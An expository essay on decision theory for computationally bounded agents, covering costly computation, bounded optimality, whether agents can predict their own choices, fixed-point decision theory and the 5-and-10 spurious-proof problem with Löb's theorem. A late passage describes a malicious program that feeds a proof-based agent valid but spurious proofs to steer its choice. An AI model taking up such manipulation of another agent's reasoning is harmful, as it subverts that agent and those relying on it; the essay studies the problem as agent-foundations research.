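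Taking computation into account explains why people pay for information that standard theory treats as worthless. Suppose a secret worth $1,000,000 to the agent is in a safe whose combination is 40 binary digits long. She has time to try 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, so her chance of opening the safe is about one in a million and the attempt is worth about 95 cents. If somebody tells her the first 20 digits, she can try every remaining combination and is certain to open it. Yet the digits contain no information about the secret itself, so the usual calculation gives them no value.

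Halpern and Pass also use penalties of this kind to explain apparent irrationality, such as the tendency to give early evidence too much weight. Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, each piece of evidence points the right way 70% of the time, and taking in a piece reduces the payoff by 0.1. The first piece raises the chance of a correct guess from 0.5 to 0.7, so it is worth taking in. Two more would raise the chance only to 0.784 and reduce the payoff by another 0.2, so it is rational to stop after one and ignore later evidence.

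The memory a strategy uses can also count against it. In experiments, people often cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma for a known number of rounds, although under standard theory they should defect throughout. Each should defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. One successful strategy, tit for tat, is to cooperate first and then copy the other player's last move. The best reply to it is to cooperate until the final round and then defect, which gains 2 points in Halpern and Pass's version but requires keeping count of the rounds. If each round counts for 10% less than the one before, those 2 points are worth only 2 × 0.9²⁰ = 0.24 in a game of 20 rounds. If using memory takes 0.25 points off a player's score, keeping count is not worth it, and tit for tat is a best reply to itself.

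Halpern and Pass acknowledge the objection that, with the right costs, this model can explain any behaviour. They reply that people do stick with strategies they know to be imperfect because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but such an explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the cost. For the repeated game, they propose getting this evidence by showing the players a counter of the remaining rounds and seeing whether their behaviour changes.

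### The best program a machine can run

Halpern and Pass's player can compute for as long as she is willing to pay. Real machines also have a fixed speed and memory, and the world doesn't wait for them. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, build these limits into a definition of rationality. For a machine M and an environment E, a bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, E), over all programs l that M can run

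where V(l, M, E) is the expected utility of what happens when M runs program l in E. In other words, it is a program that does at least as well, on average, as any other that could run on the same machine in the same environment.

Tournament chess shows how choosing the best program differs from choosing the best act. A program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move in any position, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times too long and would lose on the clock. Russell and Subramanian say that such play is computable but not feasible, because no program produces the moves in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of 2 to the power of 67,108,864 programs. At least one of these will have the best expected results against a given set of opponents, although nobody knows which one and it will sometimes miss the best move.

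The definition is easier to apply to a mail-sorting machine, which has to read the address on each letter and send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. Suppose it has three reading procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds, and acting on their results has an expected reward of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively (Russell and Subramanian use these figures to illustrate uncertain deadlines). The next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds. The slowest procedure finishes in time with probability 0.3, so running it is worth 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The 5-second procedure is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of procedures does better. A bounded-optimal program can therefore use the 5-second procedure for every letter, although the slowest would have done better whenever the next letter took 8 seconds to arrive. The prime-guessing game is a more extreme case,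 because the best machine always plays safe even though the correct answer always pays more.

Russell and Subramanian find bounded-optimal programs only for very simple agents, and expect them to be hard to find for other agents. They therefore also define a looser standard, which a program meets if it would do at least as well as any other program when run on a machine faster by some constant factor.

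Under this proposal, the theory evaluates programs instead of acts, which leaves open whether a judgment about a program also applies to the acts it produces. The proposal also shifts the optimizing from the agent to a designer, who searches for the best program for the agent to run.

### Deciding how to decide

An agent without a designer has to choose her own method of making decisions. If working out the best act takes a lot of computation, working out the best way to choose an act may take even more. Russell and Subramanian raise this problem against the idea that an agent should find the ideal amount of deliberation for each decision, since finding that amount also takes computation. Halpern and Pass admit that they don't count the computation their player would need to work out which machine is best. They assume that she already knows, for instance from long experience with the game.

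An example from Lipman shows how deciding whether to compute can raise further decisions. An agent can take $100 or a gamble that pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. If she thinks the number is equally likely to be prime or not, both options are worth $100 to her. Knowing the answer would raise her expected payoff to $150, so a test is worth up to $50. But she may not know whether her calculator can handle the number, or how long it would take. She could buy a book of algorithms, but then she must decide whether the book is worth its price, and how much thought to give to that decision.

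The regress threatens the claim that the resulting choice is rational, but it doesn't stop anyone from acting, since a machine carries out a program's first instruction without first deciding to. Economists often explain imperfect choices by supposing that people choose optimally among methods of choosing that take time and effort. But it seems inconsistent to assume that people who can't choose acts perfectly can choose methods perfectly.

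Lipman responds by putting all the levels into a single decision problem. He starts with the agent's possible acts and her uncertainty about them, then adds every procedure she could use to reduce that uncertainty before acting. She will also be uncertain about those procedures, so he adds this new uncertainty, then the procedures for reducing it, and so on. The process ends if it reaches a fixed point, a set of options that already includes every way of investigating her uncertainty about those options.

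He proves that a fixed point always exists under two main conditions. First, adding new options must not change how the agent sees the old ones. Second, the number of levels of uncertainty that a single computation can draw on must have a limit, which may be infinite. Without this limit, each enlargement would bring in too many new computations for the process to end.

Levels 1, 2, 3 and so on generally do not cover every option. A procedure might use a computation from level 1, then one from level 2, and so on upwards for as long as it runs. This procedure belongs to no finite level, so it appears as a new option only after all of them. Lipman therefore continues the construction with transfinite numbers, which extend counting beyond an infinite sequence. The ordinary sequence is enough if every computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many levels, and if there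 is a cap on the number of steps in a procedure.

At the fixed point, the agent's options include taking the $100, gambling at once, testing the number, and buying the book before deciding whether to test. She picks whichever seems best to her. Only the economist building the model has to work through the levels.

This answers the charge of inconsistency. An economist can assume that an agent chooses the best procedure by her own lights without ignoring her limitations, as long as the model includes how she sees every procedure. But the result gives the agent little guidance. Lipman takes her perceptions as given and allows them to be totally inaccurate. If she is convinced, for no good reason, that the number is composite, then gambling at once is her optimal choice. The proof also gives no method for constructing the fixed point. If she had to compare an infinite set of options by calculation,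 that would itself take work. There may not even be a best option, as Halpern and Pass allow when the set of machines is infinite.

Halpern and Pass sketch a procedure closer to what a finite agent could follow. The agent starts with a few machines that she understands, one of which "thinks". Running that machine may give her new machines to choose from, or better estimates of how the existing ones will perform. She can stop at any point and act on her current estimates. Her first estimates come from experience or instinct, not from earlier deliberation, and may be poor. Bounded optimality is a standard for judging her program from outside, by how well it does compared with others that her brain could run. It involves no regress, because a program can meet the standard without anyone having calculated that it does.

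Even at Lipman's fixed point, the agent is still uncertain about something when she acts, because no procedure can resolve her uncertainty about that procedure itself.

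## Can an agent predict its choice while making it?

An agent who is still deliberating doesn't know what she will do. If her choice is the output of a computation, she is logically uncertain about it, as she may be about a distant digit of π. It seems that halfway through deliberating, she could be 70% confident that she will take the bridge.

Some philosophers deny this. Isaac Levi put their view in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. The slogan concerns act credences, the probabilities that a deliberating agent gives to performing her own options. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?* (2002), separates two versions of it:

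- The weak thesis: an agent does not give a probability of 0 or 1 to any of the options she is choosing among.
- The strong thesis: she does not give them any probabilities at all.

The weak thesis is fairly plausible, since someone who is certain that she will take the bridge seems to have nothing left to decide. Levi prefers to say that every option must remain a serious possibility for her, because an event can have probability 0 without being impossible. Both theses apply only to the choice she is making now, so she can still predict what she will do next week, and her friends can predict what she will do today.

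The strong thesis would affect decision theory. EDT's conditional probabilities are calculated by dividing by P(A), the agent's credence that she will do A, so they are undefined if act credences don't exist. In Newcomb's problem, an agent who is 50% confident that the closed box is full, and who trusts the predictor to be right 99% of the time whichever she chooses, is committed to a 50% credence that she will one-box. Levi concludes that such cases are not proper decision problems. Rabinowicz thinks the damage is smaller. If conditional probabilities need not come from unconditional ones, an agent with no view about whether she will one-box can still be 99% confident that the box is full if she does. EDT then still recommends one-boxing, and CDT's dominance argument for two-boxing doesn't need act credences either.

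### What a bet on one's own act reveals

The main argument for the strong thesis relies on measuring credences by the prices people would pay for betting tickets. Someone who would pay at most 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains tomorrow has a 60% credence in rain, and she should be willing to pay up to $6 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains.

Suppose she is choosing between act A, which is worth $5 to her, and act B, which is worth $5.50. Somebody offers her a ticket that pays $1 if she does A. If she buys it at price c and does A, she ends up with 5 + 1 − c, which is more than 5.50 whenever c is below 0.50. So the ticket is worth buying at any price under 50 cents. By the same calculation, a $10 ticket is worth buying at any price under $9.50, and a 40-cent ticket isn't worth buying at all. If we read these prices as betting odds, the $1 ticket would indicate a credence of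 50% that she will do A, and the $10 ticket would indicate 95%. But the prices depend only on the ticket's payout and the 50-cent difference in value between the acts, so we can't use them to measure how likely she thought she was to do A.

This is Rabinowicz's reconstruction of an argument that Wolfgang Spohn published in 1977. In Levi's version, an agent is offered a ticket that pays $1 if she does B, the better act. The ticket is worth buying at any price below $1, since she can do B and collect. If that price measures her credence, she is certain that she will do B. Levi holds that an act she is certain she won't perform is no longer an option for her, so the best act would always be her only option, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. To avoid this, Levi gives up act credences.

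Spohn also had a simpler argument that act credences, the probabilities an agent assigns to her own acts, are useless. They don't appear in the expected utility formula, and she picks the act she likes best however likely she was to pick it.

### Defending act credences

Rabinowicz objects that buying a ticket on A is not the same as deciding to do A. An agent who pays 40 cents for the ticket and then does B loses her money. To rule this out, she must be certain that she will act rationally. But if she can also work out which act is rational, she will be certain which act she will choose, which violates even the weak thesis.

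A better version of the argument needs only the premise that being offered the ticket makes her more likely to do A. Rabinowicz accepts this version, but concludes only that betting is a bad way to measure act credences. Similarly, a cold thermometer changes the temperature of a drop of water, but the drop had a temperature beforehand. He also describes a bet that could work in principle. The agent agrees to trade the $1 ticket at a stated price without any idea whether she will buy or sell it. If her credence in A is 30%, she would lose 10 cents on average by buying at 40 cents or by selling at 20 cents. Only a price of 30 cents protects her in both roles, and the agreement gives her no motive to do A or to avoid it. He admits that people are rarely so uncertain about which side of a bet they will be on.

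Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, replied that an agent who is offered the bet while deliberating has four options: buy and do A, buy and do B, decline and do A, or decline and do B. All four are under her control by hypothesis, so she can't doubt that she will do A if she chooses to buy and do A. If she considers the bet by itself, she treats her act as outside her control, which means she isn't deliberating about it. Levi allowed that an agent can coherently have credences about her own acts, but argued that she can't use them to calculate expected values unless she accepts that her principles of choice never rule anything out. Without that use, he thinks, they play no role in deliberation.

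So the disagreement is about whether act credences have some other use. Rabinowicz suggests that they help an agent decide what to think about, since an option that looks unattractive and is unlikely to be chosen may not deserve much thought. They also explain why some decisions are unstable. In a well-known example, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. Suppose Death's predictions are 99% reliable and the man is 70% confident that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that Death is in Aleppo is then 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.696, so CDT favours Damascus. But as he leans towards Damascus, he becomes more confident that Death is there, and Aleppo looks safer.

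Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as this kind of feedback. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) describes it, the agent keeps revising her act credences until one of them reaches 1 or they stop changing. For the man in Damascus, they can settle at 50%, which gives him an even chance of survival in either city. His act credence matters because it is evidence about where Death is, even though Spohn is right that it is not a weight in the formula.

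James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, gives act credences a larger role. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price 2019) quotes his account. He agrees that "I am likely to do it, so I should" is always bad reasoning, but he thinks act credences are part of how deliberation causes an act. As an act A comes to look better, the agent grows more confident that she will decide on A, and deliberation normally ends when she is certain. Her growing confidence is also growing evidence that she will decide on A, because a belief about one's own decision can make itself true. On most other subjects, forming beliefs this way would be wishful thinking. Joyce therefore holds that a deliberating agent can legitimately ignore earlier evidence about what she was likely to do.

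The strong thesis also has problems of its own, which Hájek describes in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Suppose someone is 50% confident in the afternoon that he will order red wine at dinner. On the strong thesis, this credence disappears when he starts to consider the wine list, although he has learned nothing that would undermine it. Other credences disappear too. If he is choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq, he can't have a credence about whether she will worry. It also seems strange that onlookers can estimate how likely he is to choose red but he can't, even though he usually has better evidence than they do.

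### How much of the dispute is about words

Liu and Price argue that many of these disagreements are about terms. Frank Ramsey, who founded the modern theory of credence in 1926, defined credences by the bets a person would accept. Since bets on a present option can't reveal a credence, nobody has act credences in his sense. Joyce, unlike Ramsey, counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief. But both hold that an agent normally learns what she will do by deciding, and that evidence about her habits doesn't settle the question for her. Levi can agree, so long as "prediction" means a credence based on ordinary evidence.

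The answer also depends on what counts as the agent. Liu and Price imagine a person whose phone uses his purchases and restaurant bookings to constantly estimate what he will do next. If the person and the phone together count as one agent, that agent has act credences while it deliberates, but if only the person counts, he may have none.

In the companion paper *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price reply to Hájek that gaps in a person's credences are common. For example, Miss Marple was 75% confident before lunch that the butler did it. At lunch she found new evidence, and she is now pacing the garden, thinking it over. It would be misleading to say her credence is still 75%, and she hasn't yet reached a new one. Deliberation produces a gap of this kind, but Liu and Price think the gap in deliberation also has a deeper source. A person who wonders whether she believes that it is raining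 normally considers the weather, not her own mind. In the same way, a guest who wonders whether he will order toast this morning considers whether to order it. If his landlady asks whether he wants toast and then whether he expects to order toast today, the second question only repeats the first. But if she asks whether he will order toast tomorrow, he can treat the question as a request for a prediction.

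This diagnosis fits Levi and Joyce well, but no choice of definitions settles what an agent should do with evidence about herself. Vavova, in *Deliberation and prediction* (2016), discusses a woman who is thinking of training for a marathon and has kept 30% of her past exercise resolutions. A dedicated runner who needs a place from the lottery might also have a 30% chance of getting one. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both, but the first woman can decide whether to keep training, while the runner can't control the lottery. If the first woman treated her record like lottery odds, she would be mistaken about what she controls and might cause her own failure. She still shouldn't ignore her record, because it can help her plan, just as someone who knows how often smokers fail to quit can arrange support in advance. Vavova concludes that deliberation complicates prediction without preventing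 it, which seems right.

### An agent who defies predictions

Another argument for a limit on prediction doesn't depend on what we call a credence. In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell imagines a machine that predicts what people will do next and is right 99% of the time, as long as they don't see its predictions. Its new subject, Bob, is a rebel who does an act if he sees that the machine gives it a probability below 50%, and doesn't do it if he sees 50% or more. If he sees a 90% forecast that he will raise his hand, he keeps it down. If he sees a 10% forecast, he raises it, and no other number would be accurate either.

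Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true.

1. Prediction: there is a process that accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
2. Rebellion: there is a process that, when it receives a prediction of its own behaviour, always does something else.
3. Co-implementation: the rebellious process can run using the predictions of the first one.

Similar paradoxes have led people to reject either Prediction or Rebellion. The halting problem is a reason to reject its version of Prediction. People usually respond to the story of a time traveller who sets out to kill his own grandfather by rejecting Rebellion, since something must always stop him. They seldom reject Co-implementation, because there is usually no independent reason why two processes that are each possible could never run together.

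In Bob's case, then, we may reject either Prediction or Rebellion. Askell thinks rejecting Rebellion might be defensible if Bob is predicting his own choice. Perhaps he always forms an accurate prediction between intending to act and acting, and so can never defy it. If a machine makes the prediction, it is hard to see what would stop Bob from defying it. Anyone can write a program that reads "yes" or "no" and returns the other word, so in this case we should reject Prediction.

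Bob rules out only an accurate forecast that he sees before he acts, so little is lost. He follows a simple deterministic rule, and anyone who sees the machine's display can predict him perfectly. The machine could do the same if it displayed one number and secretly recorded another.

Bob is also a problem for Joyce's claim that an agent should never treat the likelihood of an act as a reason for or against it. If he enjoys defying forecasts, everyone's expectation that he will raise his hand is a good reason for him to keep it down.

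Suppose Bob's program contains the machine's program, calls it to forecast Bob's behaviour, and then does the opposite of the forecast. If the machine's program forecasts by simulating Bob, the simulated Bob also calls for a forecast, which starts another simulation, and so on forever, so Bob never receives a forecast to contradict.

### Lloyd's two results

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, derives two general results from this kind of reasoning. He represents a decider as a Turing machine that takes the description of a problem and either answers yes or no or runs forever. The first result is that no program can predict, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will answer and what the answer will be. This follows from the undecidability of the halting problem.

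Real deciders have deadlines, so Lloyd also considers deciders limited to T steps, where T grows with the length of the input. If a decider hasn't answered within T steps, that counts as a no. A program can now predict every decision by running the decider until the deadline. Lloyd's second result is that no program can predict all of these decisions within T steps.

The proof is by contradiction. Assign every decider a number. If some predictor always finished in time, we could build another contrarian decider, which takes a number k, uses the predictor to find out what decider k answers when given its own number, and returns the opposite. This decider would be essentially as fast as the predictor, so it would meet the deadline and have a number on the list. Given that number, it would have to return the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. So any general method of prediction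 must sometimes take longer than the decider takes to decide.

Lloyd applies the same reasoning to deciders that answer questions about themselves, and concludes that simulating their own decision process is less efficient than going through it. In his view, people therefore can't know what they will choose until they have thought it through, which is why they feel free even if their choices are determined.

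That conclusion goes further than the theorems, which concern methods that have to work for every decider. A particular agent may be very easy to predict. Lloyd recalls that for years he studied the menu at a Santa Fe restaurant at length and then ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would. He could have predicted this too by assuming he would order the same as last time, which takes less work than comparing the dishes.

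The second result also measures time in steps rather than seconds, so a computer that takes each step a thousand times faster than a decider could finish simulating her long before she decides. The results also don't rule out fallible forecasts. Lloyd grants that better algorithms can have ever lower failure rates, so an agent may well be 90% confident about what she will choose for lunch. His theorems therefore don't support the strong thesis, and they don't establish the weak thesis for any particular agent.

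It is doubtful that the speed of a prediction matters to freedom. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, imagine scanning a cook called John overnight and simulating him on a computer locked in a safe. The computer predicts that he will make an omelette in memory of his late wife. This should have the same implications for his freedom whether the computer finishes before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to get the right answer. They conjecture, but haven't proved, that a program able to reproduce the output of any other program must, in most cases, simulate that program step by step.

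### Choosing among predictions that come true

Suppose Bob's sister does whatever the machine forecasts, raising her hand only if it forecasts that she will. Either forecast would be accurate, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the machine should make. The philosopher David Velleman argued in 1989 that people are in the machine's position when predicting their own decisions. He called this epistemic freedom, and Joyce's account of deliberation builds on it.

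The online essay *FixDT* develops a similar idea into a decision procedure, fixed-point decision theory, which it credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat. The agent starts with a function f instead of fixed probabilities. For each probability p she might adopt, f(p) is the probability that would be correct if she adopted p. She may adopt p only if p = f(p), which makes p a fixed point of f. If f has several fixed points, she picks the one with the highest expected utility.

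Suppose an engineer connects the steering of the car at the river to the car's credence that it will take the bridge. Above 50% the car takes the bridge, below 50% it takes the tunnel, and at exactly 50% it picks at random. The table compares the car with Bob and with a coin toss, which no credence affects.

| Event | Correct probability if the credence is p | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| A fair coin lands heads | 0.5 for every p | 0.5 |
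| Bob raises his hand | 1 if p is below 0.5, otherwise 0 | None |
| The car takes the bridge | 1 if p is above 0.5, 0 if below, 0.5 at 0.5 | 0, 0.5 and 1 |

The bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel takes 35, so the car's three fixed points have expected journey times of 35, 27.5 and 20 minutes. The car adopts the fixed point with the shortest time, a credence of 1 in taking the bridge, and this credence causes it to steer towards the bridge. There is no further step in which it chooses a route, because deciding consists of selecting one of the predictions that would come true.

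Bob has no accurate credence to select. *FixDT* deals with such cases by requiring f to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point under mild mathematical conditions. Bob's sudden switch at 50% becomes a steep slope, and a credence close to 50% is accurate. The essay defends the continuity requirement as a limit on how precisely an agent can know itself. But it is still an assumption about the agent's beliefs, and Bob actually switches abruptly.

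A more serious difficulty is that the agent has to learn f from experience. Suppose the car starts out certain that it will take the tunnel, and does. One hypothesis is that it would have taken the bridge if it had been certain of that instead, and another is that it would not. Both predicted the tunnel in this case, so the outcome can't favour either, and the car may go on losing 15 minutes every day.

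Experience helps an agent whose credence is near, but not at, a fixed point if the world's response pushes that credence closer. If the car is 90% confident that it will take the bridge and takes it every time, it will learn to be more confident. But the fixed points that are easy to learn this way may be bad. In the essay's example, a news network's forecasts of bank runs cause bank runs, and each week there are slightly more than it forecast. As the network honestly corrects its forecasts, it predicts more and more runs, and so causes more of them.

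One possible remedy is to have the car's steering favour the faster route instead of simply following the car's credence, so that good predictions become the easy ones to learn. But the steering would then need to compare the routes itself, and the essay concedes that it might as well choose the best one, which brings back ordinary decision theory.

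## What goes wrong when an agent proves theorems about its own program?

An agent that can read its own source code might use proofs to decide what to do. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) explains Vladimir Slepnev's precise model of such an agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent evaluates an option by supposing that its own algorithm returns it.) The agent is a program A inside a larger program U, which represents the world, and A has the source code of both. For each option, A looks for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A returns this option, then U returns that utility". It then returns the option with the highest utility.

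Suppose the agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its utility is the number of dollars it gets. Apart from A's own code, U is very short:

```
if A returns 5: return 5
if A returns 10: return 10
```

A uses proofs, even though it would be simpler to try each option in U and look at the result, because the model is also meant for worlds that contain A's code more than once, for instance when a predictor runs a copy of it. A proof about what A returns covers every copy.

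The problem is that in the logic of these proofs, "if p then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. So if A doesn't return 10, the statement "if A returns 10, U returns 0" is true, and so is "if A returns 10, U returns a million". This does no harm while the agent can't prove which option it will return, but an agent that knows its own code may be able to prove it.

The wiki entry *5-and-10* gives a quick version of the problem. The agent reasons that it will never take $5 when it could have $10, so "A returns 5" is false and implies any payoff. Taking the $5 then seems to pay an enormous sum, and the agent takes it. This can't happen if the agent's theory proves only truths, because the agent would have to prove that it won't take the $5 and then take it. But the agent can go wrong even when everything it proves is true, because of a theorem Martin Löb published in 1955.

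### Löb's theorem

Peano arithmetic is the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so the theory can express statements about them, including statements about its own proofs. Let □P be the arithmetical sentence that P is provable in the theory, and let ⊢ P mean that the theory does prove P. Löb's theorem is:

if ⊢ □P → P, then ⊢ P

In words, if the theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. So a consistent theory can prove □P → P only for sentences it proves anyway. One might expect a good theory to prove it for every P, since □P → P only means that P is true if the theory proves it.

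*The Unprovability of Consistency* gives the proof in full. It uses a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P".

1. Suppose L is provable. Then the theory proves "if L is provable, then P". It also proves that L is provable, because it can check the proof. From these two it proves P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
2. By assumption, if P is provable, then P is true. So if L is provable, then P.
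3. The theory has now proved "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So it has proved L.
4. Since L is provable, P follows by step 2.

The argument resembles Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that he does. Löb's proof replaces "true" with "provable", and it works only for sentences P that satisfy the assumption in step 2.

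Löb's theorem also implies Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If P is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then "if P is provable, then P" amounts to the claim that the theory doesn't prove 0 = 1, and so is consistent. A theory that proved this would, by Löb's theorem, also prove 0 = 1, and so be inconsistent.

### How the agent ends up with $5

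*Embedded Agency* describes a version of the agent that takes the $10 by default. It spends some time trying to prove sentences of the form "if A returns 5, U returns x, and if A returns 10, U returns y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10.

Let S be the sentence "if A returns 5, U returns 5, and if A returns 10, U returns 0".

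1. Suppose S is provable.
2. Then A finds a proof of S. Since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
3. U therefore returns 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. A doesn't return 10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" part is false.
5. So if S is provable, S is true. This reasoning uses only the code of A and U, so the theory can carry it out and prove □S → S.
6. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves S.
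7. A finds the proof and returns 5.

Every step is valid and S is true, but the proof is spurious, since the claim about the $10 holds only because the proof leads the agent not to take it.

Step 2 needs the most from the proof search, since a proof can exist without the agent finding it. It depends on three assumptions:

- The theory has A's code, so it can work out how A would respond to a proof.
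- A searches for long enough to find a proof of S. Löb's theorem itself puts no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version for reasoners with limited memory and processing speed.
- Nothing that A might find before the proof of S would make it return 10, and the theory can prove this.

The agent with a default satisfies the last assumption, because it returns 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, whatever else it finds. An agent that acts on the first payoff it proves for each option may not. Benson-Tilsen points out that if step 2 were always available, the agent could use the same reasoning to prove that it takes the $10, and its theory would be inconsistent.

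He therefore studies an agent that knows the order of its own search. It has an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any sentence is provable, and tests each option's possible payoffs in a fixed order. If it tests 5 first for the $5 bill and 0 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $5, but if it tests 10 first for the $10 bill, it takes the $10.

Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* avoids the question of order by having another program, Q, supply the proof to A. A gets utility 5 if it takes option 1 and 10 if it doesn't. A checks Q's proof. If the proof is valid and shows that some option yields a certain utility and that not taking that option yields no more, A takes it. Otherwise A solves the problem itself.

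Q is malicious and searches through all possible proofs, but gives A only a proof of the sentence X, "if A takes option 1, U returns 5, and if it doesn't, U returns at most 5". If X is provable, Q finds the proof, A takes option 1, and X is true. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem X is provable, and A gets 5. Checking the proof doesn't protect A, because the proof is valid. Whoever selects the proofs can therefore manipulate an agent that acts on any valid proof.

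### Is the example rigged?

*Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* objects that the derivation wrongly equates "provable" with "found by this particular search". If the agent acts on the first relevant proof it finds, it may not act on S even if a proof of S exists. If it looks only for a proof of S, the derivation works, but then the agent can only return 5 or run forever, so it is unsurprising that it takes the $5.

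The objection is right about search order. But the agent with a default fits neither description, since it considers many sentences and would take the $10 if it found no proof against doing so. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, calls such agents meliorizers. They keep to a fallback option unless they can prove another is better, which is a sensible design for an agent that can't hope to prove which option is best. Still, the example depends on which bill is the default. If the agent took the $5 by default and needed a proof to take the $10, it would find one using the two lines of U.

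Fallenstein notes that a satisficer avoids the problem. It takes an option once it has proved that if it takes that option, it gets at least some fixed utility, such as 7. It needs a proof only about the option it goes on to take, so the "if" part of the statement it proved is true. Spurious proofs are about options the agent doesn't take, so they mislead only agents that compare options.

*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* reduces the failure to a simpler case. An agent can drink coffee or do something fatal. Its rule is to do the fatal thing if it can prove that it will, and otherwise to drink coffee. By Löb's theorem, it does the fatal thing. Nobody would write that rule on purpose, but the agent with a default follows something like it, because a proof that it takes the $5 would also prove S, and so would make it take the $5.

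### Acting against the proof

Vladimir Nesov proposed a repair known as the chicken rule, or playing chicken with the universe. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks for each option whether it can prove that it won't take that option. If it finds such a proof, it takes that option immediately.

The theory can prove from U's code that taking the $10 yields 10. If S were provable too, the theory would prove that taking the $10 yields both 10 and 0, and therefore that A doesn't take it. The chicken rule would then make A take the $10, so the theory would have proved a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, S isn't provable. A finds only the correct payoffs and takes the $10 without using the rule.

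Benson-Tilsen proves that, for agents that know their search order, testing the highest possible payoff first for every option is the only strategy sure to find the best option whatever the payoffs are. This works like the chicken rule, because an option that the agent could prove it won't take would seem to have the highest payoff. He still finds the rule unsatisfying, because the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge and it isn't clear that it would keep the rule if it could edit its code.

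As stated, the rule also requires an oracle, because no program can determine in every case that a sentence has no proof. *A solution to spurious counterfactuals* describes a version for an ordinary computer. While the agent looks for a proof of an option's payoff, it also looks for a proof that it won't take the option, and if it finds such a proof, it takes the option. If the theory is consistent and the shortest proof of the payoff has length n, any proof that the agent won't take the option must be longer than n. The agent therefore can't use such a proof to dismiss the option before it finds the payoff. A programmer can increase the margin by having the agent look for slightly longer versions of these proofs, say up to length n + 100.

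*A simple approach to 5-and-10* needs no explicit chicken rule. Its agent finds every payoff it can prove for each option and judges the option by the highest. Since it can prove that the $10 bill yields 10, it would take the $5 only if it could prove that the $5 yields at least 10. If it did, it would get 5, so its theory would have proved a falsehood. However, an ordinary search never finishes checking all proofs. If the agent stops at the first proof, the original problem returns. The essay leaves open whether the problem also returns if the agent checks all proofs up to some maximum length.

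### Preferring short proofs and hiding the code

Another possible repair is to search for short proofs first. The correct payoffs follow from two lines of U, while the spurious proof has to go through Löb's theorem and A's own code. But Slepnev points out that the correct proof may not be shorter in a more complicated world. Suppose U performs a long calculation before it returns 10. A proof of the correct payoff now has to trace that calculation, while the spurious proof stays about the same length because A never reaches that part of U. An agent that looks first at options with short proofs could then take the worse option. If the long calculation ended in 0 instead of 10, the same agent might make the right choice for a spurious reason.

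The failure requires the theory to include information about how A will respond to a proof, so a designer could leave that information out. *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* and *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* both propose that the agent reason about altered copies of itself. To evaluate taking the $10, A considers a copy that differs from it only in automatically taking the $10 in this decision. The copy's choice doesn't depend on what anyone proves, so the argument from Löb's theorem doesn't apply.

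This solves the 5-and-10 problem, but a commenter on the second essay calls it "basically CDT". In Newcomb's problem with a predictor who runs A, if the agent imagines an altered copy only in front of the boxes, the prediction stays the same whichever option it considers, so two-boxing always looks $1,000 better. To alter the predictor's copy as well, someone would first have to find every copy of A in the world, but the agent was meant to prove theorems about A so that it could recognise its copies by itself. The second essay acknowledges that its agent would also defect against programs that read its code and cooperate only if its cooperation is what makes them cooperate.

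### Replacing proofs with probabilities

A related problem is how an agent can keep its properties over time. Earlier work on this problem required agents to prove that their actions met some standard, and Löb's theorem was an obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) instead studies agents that maximise expected utility. These agents rely on probabilities rather than proofs, so they might seem to be safe from Löb's theorem.

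In the 5-and-10 problem, such an agent would compare its expected utility given that it takes the $5 with its expected utility given that it takes the $10. If it becomes certain that it won't take the $10, calculating probabilities conditional on taking it means dividing by zero, so the expected utility of taking it is undefined. An agent that decides this way therefore has a practical reason to follow the weak thesis about act credences and not give any of its options a probability of 0 or 1.

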